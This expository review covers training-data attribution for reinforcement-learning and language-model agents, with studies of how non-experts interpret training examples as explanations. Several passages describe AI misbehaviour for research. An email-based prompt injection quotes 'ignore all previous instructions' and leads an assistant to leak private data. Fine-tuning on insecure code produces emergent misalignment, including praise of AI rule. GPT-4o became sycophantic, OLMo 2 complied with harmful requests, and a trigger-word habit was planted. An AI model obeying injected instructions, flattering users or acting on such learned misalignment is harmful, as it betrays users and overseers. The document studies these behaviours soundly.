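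Bae and colleagues trace the gap between influence functions and retraining to five sources, three of which accounted for most of it. First, retraining starts from scratch, whereas influence functions start from the finished weights. Second, influence functions include a term that keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Third, developers often stop training before the error reaches its minimum, so further training would change the model even if no data were removed. The other two sources, approximating a curve by a straight line and solving the equations imprecisely, contributed much less for most networks.

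"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concludes that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually have in mind. For a self-driving car that had an accident during training, an influence function estimates how the finished car would change if it partly unlearned the accident, not how it would behave if it had been trained without it. This difference may not matter for finding mislabelled examples, but it matters more for an explanation that claims the car would not brake if the accident had never happened.

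*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later adopts the same interpretation for large language models, which developers rarely train until the error stops falling. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves that, under certain assumptions, following an example's effect through every training step eventually gives nearly the same answer as an influence function. The proof doesn't require training to have a single best solution, which neural networks lack. In a test on data about concrete, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

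That paper also attributes much of the disagreement with retraining to noise, whereas Bae and colleagues attribute it to a difference in what is being estimated. Both explanations may be right. Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each removed example, so chance could account for some of their low correlations. More runs would reduce the noise, but the method would still estimate the effect of partial unlearning, not what would have happened without the accident.

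### When retraining costs too much

Better statistics can reduce the number of training runs engineers need. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from as few as two models per subset and corrected for it, reproducing the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets. For the image classifier, estimates from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

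Researchers can also retrain for only part of the run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests attributions within separate windows of training, removing 1 per cent of the data 48 times in each. This measures the data's effect during that window, though later training may have undone it. Removing a method's top-ranked experiences as a group and comparing the result with that of removing a random group also needs few runs, but it does not test any single experience that the user sees.

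The proximal Bregman response function takes less compute than full retraining because its optimisation starts from the finished weights. Bae and colleagues optimised it for half as many rounds as the original training in their experiments. Agreement with it shows that an influence function was calculated well, but not that the agent would have acted differently without the experience.

Developers can first test an approximate method on a small agent for which the exact answers are known. Irfan and colleagues suggest using their tabular results as a reference, and a method that couldn't find the accident in episode 435 would deserve little trust on a larger agent. Finding it would be weaker evidence that the method works on a neural network, which uses the same weights in many situations, so an experience in one place can affect actions almost anywhere. If developers can't run any of these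 checks, they can still show a passenger a similar accident from the log, as long as they present it as something that happened in training and don't say the agent acted because of it.

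## Tracing what language-model agents do to their training

A language-model agent combines a language model with tools such as a search engine, an email account or a payment system. The model writes text, and the program around it carries out any instructions in that text. If the agent issues a refund that nobody asked for, the company may want to know what in the model's training led to it. This is the same causal question as in the braking car example, but nobody can rerun the whole training of a large language model for every action a customer asks about.

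### Training stages and the current context

Developers usually train these models in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. During fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. Many developers then train it further on pairs of better and worse answers, or with reinforcement learning on answers the model writes itself. Researchers use the term "post-training" for all the stages after pretraining.

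*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data of one version of OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish its data. The model learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Post-training supplied 1.6 billion of those tokens, or about one in 2,900. An agent's action can have causes in every stage of training. When an agent grants a refund, for example, pretraining may have taught it what refunds are, fine-tuning may have made it accommodating, and reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for satisfying customers. An explanation that names one example from one stage leaves out any causes in the other stages.

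The model's action depends on its training data and its context, which includes the user's request, the conversation so far, stored notes and the results of any tools. The log-probability that a model trained on data D takes action a in context c is log p(a | c; D). Training-data attribution estimates how this value changes when D changes and c stays the same, while context attribution keeps the trained model and changes c.

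People say a model "learned" something both when training changes its weights and when the information is only in its context, so the two are easy to confuse. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal. A user tells it that an expensive gaming laptop helped him earn $800. When he later asks about a $1,000 office chair, the assistant recommends it. The story about the laptop was in the assistant's context and the model's weights hadn't changed, but a person might still say that it had learned from the laptop.

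To find such causes, Qian and colleagues show the model the recorded interaction piece by piece and measure how much each new piece raises the probability of the final action:

gain of piece i = log p(a | pieces 1 to i) − log p(a | pieces 1 to i − 1).

They then look at single sentences within the pieces that matter most. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely and the sentence alone makes the action likely. In another case, a user asked an assistant to read an email about a project. The email contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and send private address data to a stranger, and the assistant obeyed. The method correctly identified this instruction as the cause of this leak, but only the assistant's training can explain why it obeys instructions it finds in an email.

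The evaluation covered eight recorded cases. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct 94 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for simply removing one sentence at a time. Since people's judgments determined which sentences were correct, this test measures plausibility.

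Context is much easier to test, however, because an engineer can delete a sentence and rerun the model in seconds. It makes sense to do this before looking for a cause in the training data. If the model no longer recommends the chair once the laptop story is deleted, an explanation that mentions only training would mislead the user.

### Matching the model's words to its training data

The quickest way to connect an answer to the training data is to look for the same words in both. OLMoTrace does this for OLMo models within seconds. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can find them without reading the whole text.

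It first finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. To pick the most distinctive ones, it multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which favours long passages and rare words. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length in the researchers' test. For each passage, the user sees up to ten training documents, ranked by how many words they share with the whole conversation.

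A non-expert can check for herself whether a model's wording matches its training data, and such a match can be useful. When OLMo stated that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same wording in the training data, and the user could open the document and judge whether its source was reliable. OLMoTrace also matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits.

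Neither match shows what caused the model to write those words. If the developers removed the matching documents about the Space Needle, the model would probably still know the date from documents that phrase it differently. When a passage occurs more than ten times, OLMoTrace also picks ten of the documents at random. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as having a causal effect on the answer. When they tested the documents' relevance in an early version, a human expert gave the first document shown an average score of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3. But this score measures whether a document is about the same topic, so it's another test of plausibility.

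Matching also misses sources whose wording has changed. In preliminary tests, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) used OLMoTrace to search for the source of code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each search scored 1 if the true source came first in the results, a half if it came second, and so on. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method, because every new name interrupts the match. It did better for passages of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed item.

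An agent's action may contain hardly any wording to match against the training data. A refund might consist of the name of a payment function and an order number. The training data could include a manual for that function, but the customer couldn't learn from it why the agent used the function for her order.

### Gradients and a planted habit

Gradient methods can link a training passage to a model's output even when the two share no wording. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights by approximating the part of the calculation that takes the most compute. The patterns of influence became more abstract as models grew, which suggests that word matching misses more in larger models. A surprising limitation was that a training passage's estimated influence fell almost to zero when its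 key phrases appeared in reverse order, even though a human reader might consider the two versions equally informative.

More recent studies apply gradient-based tracing to reinforcement learning, where the training data include answers that the model wrote. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* scores each episode in a PPO buffer by whether it pushes the weights in the direction that makes a set of good worked solutions more likely. It then drops the episodes with negative scores and gives more weight to the most helpful of those that remain.

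*Learning from the Right Rollouts* tested this method on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The method was significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of the 45 reported combinations of model, task and accuracy measure. On school mathematics problems, for example, the smallest model answered 46 per cent correctly, compared with 40 per cent under standard PPO. Discarding half the episodes at random gave worse results, so the scores contain real information. The paper also reports that, among episodes that reached the right answer, those with negative scores more often contained faulty or nonsensical reasoning.

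Liu and colleagues used their RL-IF method, which follows a record through several rounds of training, to make a language model with 2.7 billion weights less toxic. On average, filtering the training data reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training did. As with the walking robots, these gains in training don't show that a high-scoring answer caused a particular action.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this by planting a habit with a known cause. Nautiyal first gave a model with 1.5 billion weights ten examples in which the invented word "frobnitz" was followed by another, "QZXBT", then put it through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, about half of the model's answers could earn an 8-point bonus for containing "QZXBT". An attribution method should be able to find the answers that received this bonus.

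At first, the methods seemed to succeed. The table shows what share of the answers that each method ranked highest had really received the bonus, in three training runs with different random seeds:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the gradient matches the habit | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |

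The ranking in the first row is more than four times as good as chance, but the one in the second row is about equally good and used no information about the habit.

The reason lies in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, here four, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

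If all four answers get 0 points, none has an advantage over the others, so the model learns nothing from the group. If one of them gets the bonus, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so that answer has an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5. The large gradients therefore come from the bonus itself. A method can find the steps in which the model learned something without identifying what it learned. Within the early steps, no method did noticeably better than chance, partly because all the answers in one step shared a single score.

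Nautiyal then scored answers separately, using new ones from a saved version of the model because the original text wasn't in the logs. By that stage, 82 to 93 per cent of the answers contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Ranking answers by their probability under the model worked at least as well as using the gradients. After a correction for this probability, the gradient's match with the habit separated answers with the word from answers without it on two of the three seeds. The scores were 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the second model, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly better than chance.

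Retraining gave a much clearer result. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without the answers that had received it lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect on any seed. On the first seed, the habit still appeared in about 65 per cent of tests after the removal, which Nautiyal attributes to the ten examples from before reinforcement learning. Explaining that model's habit by the reward alone would be accurate but would leave out most of the cause.

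The study covers one small model and one artificial word, so it doesn't show how well gradients work in general. But the habit had a concentrated cause that should have been unusually easy to find. The gradient of the trigger word alone matched the habit on all three seeds, and Nautiyal suggests scoring short passages instead of whole answers. For now, a user who is shown one training answer as the reason for an agent's action has little protection against being misled by a coincidence of gradient size or by fluent wording.

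### Changing the data and training again

Researchers who suspect a particular cause of a model's behaviour can test it through controlled retraining. The best-known example is *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended harming people, for instance, or praised the idea of AI ruling over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

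This comparison alone might only show that fine-tuning on code damages a model. Betley and colleagues therefore fine-tuned other models on secure code, and these did not become broadly misaligned. They also kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned either. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, which depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

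If the researchers had only removed all 6,000 examples, they would have learned that the examples mattered but not which feature of them did. However, as with the trajectory clusters in Seaquest, the evidence is about the whole set, not any single example.

Later work has looked for the responsible data inside larger training sets, but the evidence is weaker. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Vetter and colleagues that linked emergent misalignment to documents that activate certain "persona" features in the model. Nautiyal notes that the study established a correlation but did not show that these documents helped cause the misalignment.

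### OpenAI's account of a flattering model

Developers sometimes publicly explain a model's behaviour by its training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

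According to the second post, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

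Going back to the earlier model tested the update as a whole. If the flattery goes away when the old version returns, something in the update caused it. The claim about the thumbs-up ratings is more specific, and OpenAI presented it as an early assessment. In its posts, OpenAI did not report training a model without that signal but with all the other changes. To separate the effects of three changes and their interactions, the company would have needed eight versions of the model, one for each combination.

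Non-experts can easily understand the explanation because they know that someone who depends on approval may start to flatter, which also makes it plausible. It may well be correct, but the posts don't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Even a correct explanation this general might not lead to a particular training example. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which the causes of sycophancy were spread so widely through a preference dataset that filtering them out meant removing much of it.

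### A stronger case from OLMo 2

Outside researchers have since traced a different fault in a publicly released model, OLMo 2, and checked the result by retraining (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*). They could do this because OLMo 2 has published data and intermediate versions. The model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, but refused the same request without it. They found this without looking for it, by grouping changes in the model's answers with the training examples that seemed to favour them.

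The problem appeared during a stage called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each training example has a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one, and the model learns to prefer the accepted answer. OLMo 2's DPO stage used 378,341 examples. Other language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them. In some examples, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

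To find the responsible examples, the researchers compared activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text. For the behaviour, they took the average activations for a compliant answer and subtracted those for a refusal. For each training example, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. The score is the cosine similarity of the two differences, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

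score = cos(compliant answer − refusal, accepted answer − rejected answer).

Calculating this for all the examples cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for asking another language model to judge each example.

The score measures only similarity, so Xiao and Aranguri either removed the 30,000 highest-ranked examples or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, then repeated the DPO stage from the same starting model. They gave each retrained model 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions and collected 100 answers to each request. Removing the examples lowered the harmful response rate by about 63 per cent, to 2.9 per cent. Swapping the answers lowered it by 78 per cent, to 1.7 per cent. Both results were better than those of the gradient method and the language-model judge.

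Removing these examples gives a better estimate of how much of the behaviour they caused than swapping their answers, because swapping also trains the model to refuse. Some of the extra reduction therefore comes from training that wasn't in the original data. Since other models had written all the answers beforehand, the replay effect and the interventional effect are the same here, as they were for the level designer trained on recorded sessions.

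This evidence is stronger than OpenAI's because Xiao and Aranguri changed the suspected data and measured the behaviour again. However, it concerns a group of 30,000 examples, nearly 8 per cent of the set. A faithful explanation for a user could be "the model does this more often because some of its training examples rewarded harmful answers". Showing her one of these examples might help her understand this explanation, but nobody has tested whether the model would have refused her request without that example.

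### Asking the model what it learned

A language model can also answer questions about its own training, which seems the most natural kind of explanation. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier of two options in economic decisions. The training examples did not describe this tendency, yet the model afterwards described itself as bold and inclined to take risks. Models trained on flawed code likewise reported that they wrote insecure code. The researchers knew what each model had learned, so they could check whether its self-description was accurate.

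These models correctly described a tendency, such as taking risks, but didn't identify the training examples that caused it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, by Goel and colleagues, also from 2025, takes a more direct approach by training a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. The add-on is trained using many copies of a model that were fine-tuned in known ways. It can reveal a hidden behaviour or summarise new knowledge, but this method also describes the overall change and doesn't trace a particular action to a particular training example.

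A model's account of a single action deserves more suspicion, since even the reasoning it writes while solving a problem may not be what produces its answer. If a customer-service agent says "I gave you a refund because I was trained on complaints like yours", it may only be giving the answer that sounds most plausible. Developers would have to test that claim by retraining the model, as they would for any other attribution.

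## How non-experts read a training example

An attribution can pass a retraining test and still mislead the person who sees it. An old Mario level or a recording of a past drive shows what happened in training, but the viewer has to work out how it relates to the agent's latest action.

### Four readings of an old level

When a designer asks about a floating Goomba and is shown a level from training, she can interpret that level in at least four ways. Each leads her to expect something different from the agent.

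| Reading | What she concludes | What she expects next |
|---|---|---|
| Similar case | The agent has met levels like hers before | Whatever usually happens in such levels |
| Precedent | The agent copied the Goomba from the old level | More pieces of the old level in similar places |
| Goal | The agent is building something like the old level | The parts of the old level that hers still lacks |
| Cause | Learning from that session made the Goomba more likely | Nothing definite |

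A training-history explanation makes only the claim in the last row. That claim is also the least useful to her for prediction, because she can know that a session pushed the agent towards Goombas without knowing where the next one will go.

The readings also need different tests, and an explanation could pass either one but fail the other. Retraining without the session checks the causal reading. Checking the goal reading would mean following the agent over several turns to see whether the new level becomes more like the old one.

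Khadivpour and Guzdial hope that designers will read the level they are shown as the agent's goal, but their method only traces the most active filter back to a session that helped to shape it. If a different filter is the most active on the next turn, the tool may show a different old level. A designer who had taken the first level for a goal would then conclude that the agent had changed its plan, although it never had one. At most eight old levels can appear in their set-up, so two designers working on very different levels may also see the same one and both believe that the agent is steering them towards it.

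Khadivpour and Guzdial themselves describe the agent as if it had intentions when they discuss the floating Goomba, suggesting that the user might realise it "wants to generate a level including some goombas as enemies". They add that the ground the agent placed at the top and bottom of the screen is consistent with both the old level and what the user had already built. The ground is therefore poor evidence of a goal, because an agent that merely continued the user's pattern would have added it too.

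Even reading a training example as a similar case can take effort. In the image-recognition study by Khadivpour and colleagues, a network mistook a dark cat for a dog, and the responsibility method returned a picture of a dog against a dark background. The researchers concede that this picture may seem unusual next to the cat, but argue that darkness links the two. They support this with a separate explanation that highlights the parts of the cat picture the network relied on. Someone shown only the dog picture would have had to guess the link.

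Nobody would interpret certain training events as showing the agent's goal. A passenger who sees a recording of his car leaving the road won't think the car is trying to do it again. He is more likely to think it remembers the accident and wants to avoid another. This seems closer to the truth, but it still credits the car with a memory and a wish.

### Reasons and causal histories

In *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004), the psychologist Bertram Malle separates a person's reasons from the causal history of those reasons. Reasons are the beliefs and desires someone acts on. A driver brakes because he thinks a child is about to run into the road. The causal history is whatever gave him such beliefs and desires, perhaps a strict instructor or an accident the year before. It can explain his braking even if he isn't thinking about the instructor at the time.

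A training event is part of the causal history of an agent's action. Leaving the road in episode 435 lowered one number in the braking car's table of values, but the table contains no record of the accident.

The word "because" doesn't mark this difference. "The car brakes because it left the road here in training" could describe how a habit formed, or it could mean that the car has the accident in mind. The phrase from Khadivpour and colleagues, "this is what I (the AI) learned that led me to do that", is just as ambiguous, since "led me" suggests a cause while "what I learned" sounds like knowledge the speaker is now using. Their earlier paper posed two questions to the agent, "How did you learn to do that action?" and "What did you learn that led you to make that decision?" An old level partly answers the first, but the second is about something the agent knows, so a person will tend to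 hear the answer as a reason.

In *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017), Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue that people regard autonomous systems as intentional agents and will expect explanations in the terms they use to explain each other's actions. Their *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) compared how people explained human and robot behaviour. Participants used the same kinds of explanation for both, including reasons, though at somewhat different rates. If people attribute reasons to a robot unprompted, they may well interpret a training event as one of those reasons. This is an inference, because de Graaf and Malle did not test explanations that cite training.

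Other observations are consistent with this, such as the game designer's remark that the Mario agent was adding something to help the players. Admoni writes that explanations built from selected trajectories leave users to infer intent from partial evidence, but this is a criticism of existing methods, not a result of her own experiments.

Mistaking a cause for an intention would matter in practice because intentions carry over to new situations. A driver who wants to stay on the road will also slow down on ice. But an accident on one bend may not change how the car with its table behaves on another. A passenger who believes the accident taught the car to be careful will expect it to be careful in places where it never learned to be.

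A good argument against this worry is that people often explain habits and skills by how they were learned, and listeners understand them. When we hear that a typist puts two spaces after a full stop because she learned on a typewriter, we don't conclude that she is trying to produce a typewritten page. A learned policy resembles a habit more than a considered decision, so non-experts may already have the right concept for understanding it. In Malle's account, people also cite causal histories to explain a tendency or the behaviour of many people, because no single reason covers every instance.

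Wording may then determine which way a person understands the explanation. "This car tends to brake early on bends like this one, since it once left the road here in training" suggests a habit, while "I braked because I left the road here" suggests a memory and a motive. Researchers could compare the two wordings by asking people to retell the explanation in their own words and counting how often they say that the car "wants" or "remembers" something. They could also ask what the car will do on an icy road, to find out whether people who use these verbs also have false expectations of the car or are just using a manner of speaking.

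### Picking out the attributed trajectory

Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether people agree with their attributions of an agent's moves to past trajectories. They recruited ten people who fully understood the task in their small grid world. Participants saw a move, such as going right from cell (1,1), along with four trajectories. The method had attributed the move to two of them, and the researchers had chosen one at random and one from a different cluster. Participants picked the trajectory that best explained the move in one task and all the relevant trajectories in the other.

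Participants chose an attributed trajectory as the best explanation 70 per cent of the time, averaged over three such trials. Guessing would give 50 per cent, because two of the four options counted as correct. If all ten people took part in all three trials, they chose an attributed trajectory 21 times out of 30, and guessing would produce a result at least that high about one time in fifty. But the evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because ten people judging the same three moves do not provide 30 independent results.

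When participants picked all the trajectories they considered relevant, nine of the ten on average included one of the two attributed trajectories. In some cases, they picked the other no more often than a random one. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people can overlook the actual factors behind a decision. They also count the 30 per cent of choices that went to other trajectories as human failures and see them as a sign that people need attribution tools.

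This treats the method's output as correct, but the retraining behind it tested only whole clusters, so a participant who rejected part of that output may have been right.

Deshmukh and colleagues' study measures plausibility, though they present it as a measure of utility. Participants chose the trajectories that seemed right to them but didn't use the explanations for anything. They could do well just by looking for a path that crosses the agent's cell and turns the same way. If people choose like that, the nearest-neighbour baseline, which shows the most similar training example regardless of what the agent learned from it, might score higher than the attribution method. A more demanding version of the study would include a trajectory that looks very similar to the agent's situation but comes from a cluster whose removal didn't change the agent's move.

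Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study with 20 people when they tried to reproduce the method. About 72.5 per cent picked an attributed trajectory as the best explanation, close to the original 70 per cent. In the other task, about 63 per cent picked all the attributed trajectories. This result is hard to judge without a count of wrong choices, because a person who selects all four options also selects both attributed ones.

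At least 85 per cent of this sample had studied mathematics, computing or engineering, and the true share could be higher because the reported backgrounds add up to only 90 per cent. Such people are used to reading grids of arrows, so the study is weak evidence of how a game designer or a car passenger would do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained figures slightly above the original ones, but still state that they "can not confirm" the claim that humans correctly identify the attributed trajectories.

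Another team repeated the work in the same year and extended the human study (Feng, Bot and colleagues, 2024, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*). They found the method effective, but their participants' results suggest that its explanations are harder to interpret in more complex environments. One would expect this if people rely on visible similarity. A viewer can compare two paths in a grid at a glance, but in Seaquest she has to compare series of game frames in which several things move at once, and she may not know which of them matters.

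### Explanations that only feel informative

People can be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked people about to use a photocopier to let them go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed when told the experimenter was in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. People seem to examine a reason more closely when more depends on it, which suggests that a passenger might be harder to satisfy than someone deciding about a Goomba.

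Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones.

A random training example could easily seem to explain an agent's action. Any two Mario levels share features such as ground, pipes or enemies, so a designer who looks for a connection will usually find one. A study that asks people to rate attributed examples therefore needs a control group that sees random examples presented in the same way. If both groups give similar ratings, the ratings reflect the presence of an example, not the quality of the attribution.

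People also overestimate how much they understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how the devices worked and rated themselves again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion among non-technical users of explainable AI. They showed 40 participants in moderated sessions and 107 online workers how much each input had contributed to a model's individual predictions. Participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers had examined their understanding.

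Those explanations concerned inputs, but the procedure would work equally well for training examples. A designer could rate her understanding after seeing the old level, predict what the agent will do at a gap, a pipe and a row of Goombas, and then rate her understanding again. A large drop would mean her first rating was unreliable.

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied how ordinary users respond to training examples. They added explanations to an online game in which 1,150 people drew objects for a program to recognise. When the program failed, some players saw training drawings of the object they had meant to draw. These players felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Other players saw similar-looking drawings of different objects, which did not always improve their opinion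 of the program, possibly because the drawings exposed its limitations.

If a player draws a cat and the program labels it a dog, typical cat drawings from the training data show what the program has learned to recognize as a cat, but not why it chose "dog". Training drawings of dogs that resemble the player's cat might show that. So a player may feel better informed by the typical cats even though they reveal less about the mistake, and a developer who chose explanations by user satisfaction would risk choosing them.

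Khadivpour and colleagues also collected opinions from non-experts. They showed each of 300 online workers two kinds of explanation for an image classifier's decisions and asked which was more understandable. Four of the six kinds are relevant here:

| Kind of explanation | Times chosen as more understandable |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | 59 |
| Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of the image | 59 |
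| Most similar training image | 50 |
| Training image chosen by influence functions | 46 |

The text gives 75 viewers for each kind of explanation, but the design implies 100, since 300 people each saw two of the six kinds. With 100 viewers, a kind that people found no better or worse than the rest would be chosen 50 times. Responsibility was chosen 59 times, which is a modest lead with 100 viewers but would be a striking one with 75. The most similar training image, which reflects nothing about how the network learned, was exactly average.

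Participants also had to guess what the classifier predicted, and their guesses didn't always match their opinions of the explanations. Khadivpour and colleagues suspect that some people believed they understood an explanation but couldn't work out the prediction from it. They warn that careless use of their method could give users an oversimplified picture of a model, which could put them at risk when the details of its decisions matter.

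### What experts and non-experts prefer

An explanation's vocabulary can strongly affect how non-experts rate it. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, showed online workers what a robot did in four scenarios, such as crossing rooms to reach a table. The robot then explained its move in one of two ways. The technical version gave the action's Q-value, the robot's estimate of future reward, as in "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.621". The other gave an 89.7 per cent probability of reaching the table.

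Of 228 participants, the researchers excluded the fifth or so who had finished in less than five minutes. They then compared the 84 people who rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10 with the 22 who rated it at 8 to 10. Some explanations covered only the action the robot took, while others contrasted it with an alternative. The average ratings, from 0 for "not at all useful" to 10 for "extremely useful", were as follows:

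| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, action only | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-value, with an alternative | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Probability, action only | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Probability, with an alternative | 7.88 | 8.15 |

Overall, non-experts rated the technical version 1.94 and the probabilities 7.56, while experts rated them 7.33 and 8.36. Results from experts, or from people who have studied computing, may therefore be a poor guide to what other users will accept.

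These ratings don't show that non-experts learned more from the probabilities. One of the ways in which Cruz and colleagues calculated them was directly from the Q-value:

probability ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q-value / total reward) + 1.

With a total reward of 1, a Q-value of 0.621 gives 0.897, or the 89.7 per cent in the example. The two sentences can therefore be based on the same number, but only one uses a unit that people know. That familiar unit could also mislead people, who will probably assume that the robot succeeds about nine times in ten from that position. The survey did not ask participants what they thought the number meant or what the robot would do next. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness may not have been participants' main concern, because they did not carry out the tasks themselves.

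The preference for hearing about an alternative is less certain. Each kind of explanation was paired with a different robot action, so people may have been reacting to the action rather than the explanation. The reported significance tests also compare each rating with the midpoint of 5, not with the rating for the other kind. Still, the result somewhat supports explanations that say what the car would otherwise have done, such as "without this mishap, the car would have driven straight on".

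Non-experts may rate a training example highly just because it contains no Q-values. Those ratings would show that they find it approachable, but they could rate it just as highly if they mistook a cause of the agent's action for the agent's goal.

### Asking users whether they want training examples

Most research on training-data attribution has started from the mathematics, and only a few researchers have asked potential users what they need. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners. The model developers cared a great deal about the quality of training data but relied mainly on their own experience to select it. End users wanted explanations that would help them interact better with a model. They were open to training data as a form of explanation but did not necessarily prioritize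 it. The participants were largely unfamiliar with attribution methods and didn't use them, so their answers reflect expectations rather than experience.

More generally, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, want researchers to start with what users need and develop methods to suit, instead of perfecting a method and then looking for a use. For the level editor, this would mean finding out whether designers want to know where a Goomba came from. They might prefer to know what the agent will add next, or how to make it stop.

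Anik and Bunt study explanations that describe a whole training dataset. In one of their two 2024 papers from the University of Manitoba's *Data-Centric Explanations* project, they examine how such explanations can help people criticise an AI system, and whether the style of presentation affects their criticisms. Describing the whole dataset avoids suggesting that the agent was copying or pursuing one example, but it doesn't show a designer why a particular Goomba appeared. In their other paper, they discuss the difficulty of recruiting diverse participants for studies of explainable AI, a problem illustrated by the 20 people in the trajectory study.

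## Whether non-experts predict and correct agents better

People may find an old Mario level or a recorded accident helpful as an explanation and still be unable to predict what the agent will do next. Studies therefore have to measure usefulness by how well people perform a task with the explanation, compared with a group that does the same task without it.

### Four tasks

Researchers most often ask people to predict the agent's next action. For example, a designer sees a half-finished level and guesses what the agent will add. An explanation of the action she has to guess may give the answer away. But if she studies explanations of earlier actions and then guesses in a new situation without an explanation, a better score means she has learned something about the agent.

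People can also try to identify an error, either by picking out the action that went wrong or by finding the cause of a failure. A passenger in a self-driving car who can do this may know sooner when to take over.

Correcting the agent means changing something so that it behaves as the user wants. If the agent keeps learning during use, the designer can penalise it by deleting a Goomba. Engineers can also remove a training session and retrain the agent. A proper test has to include the agent's later behaviour, because a sensible correction can still fail.

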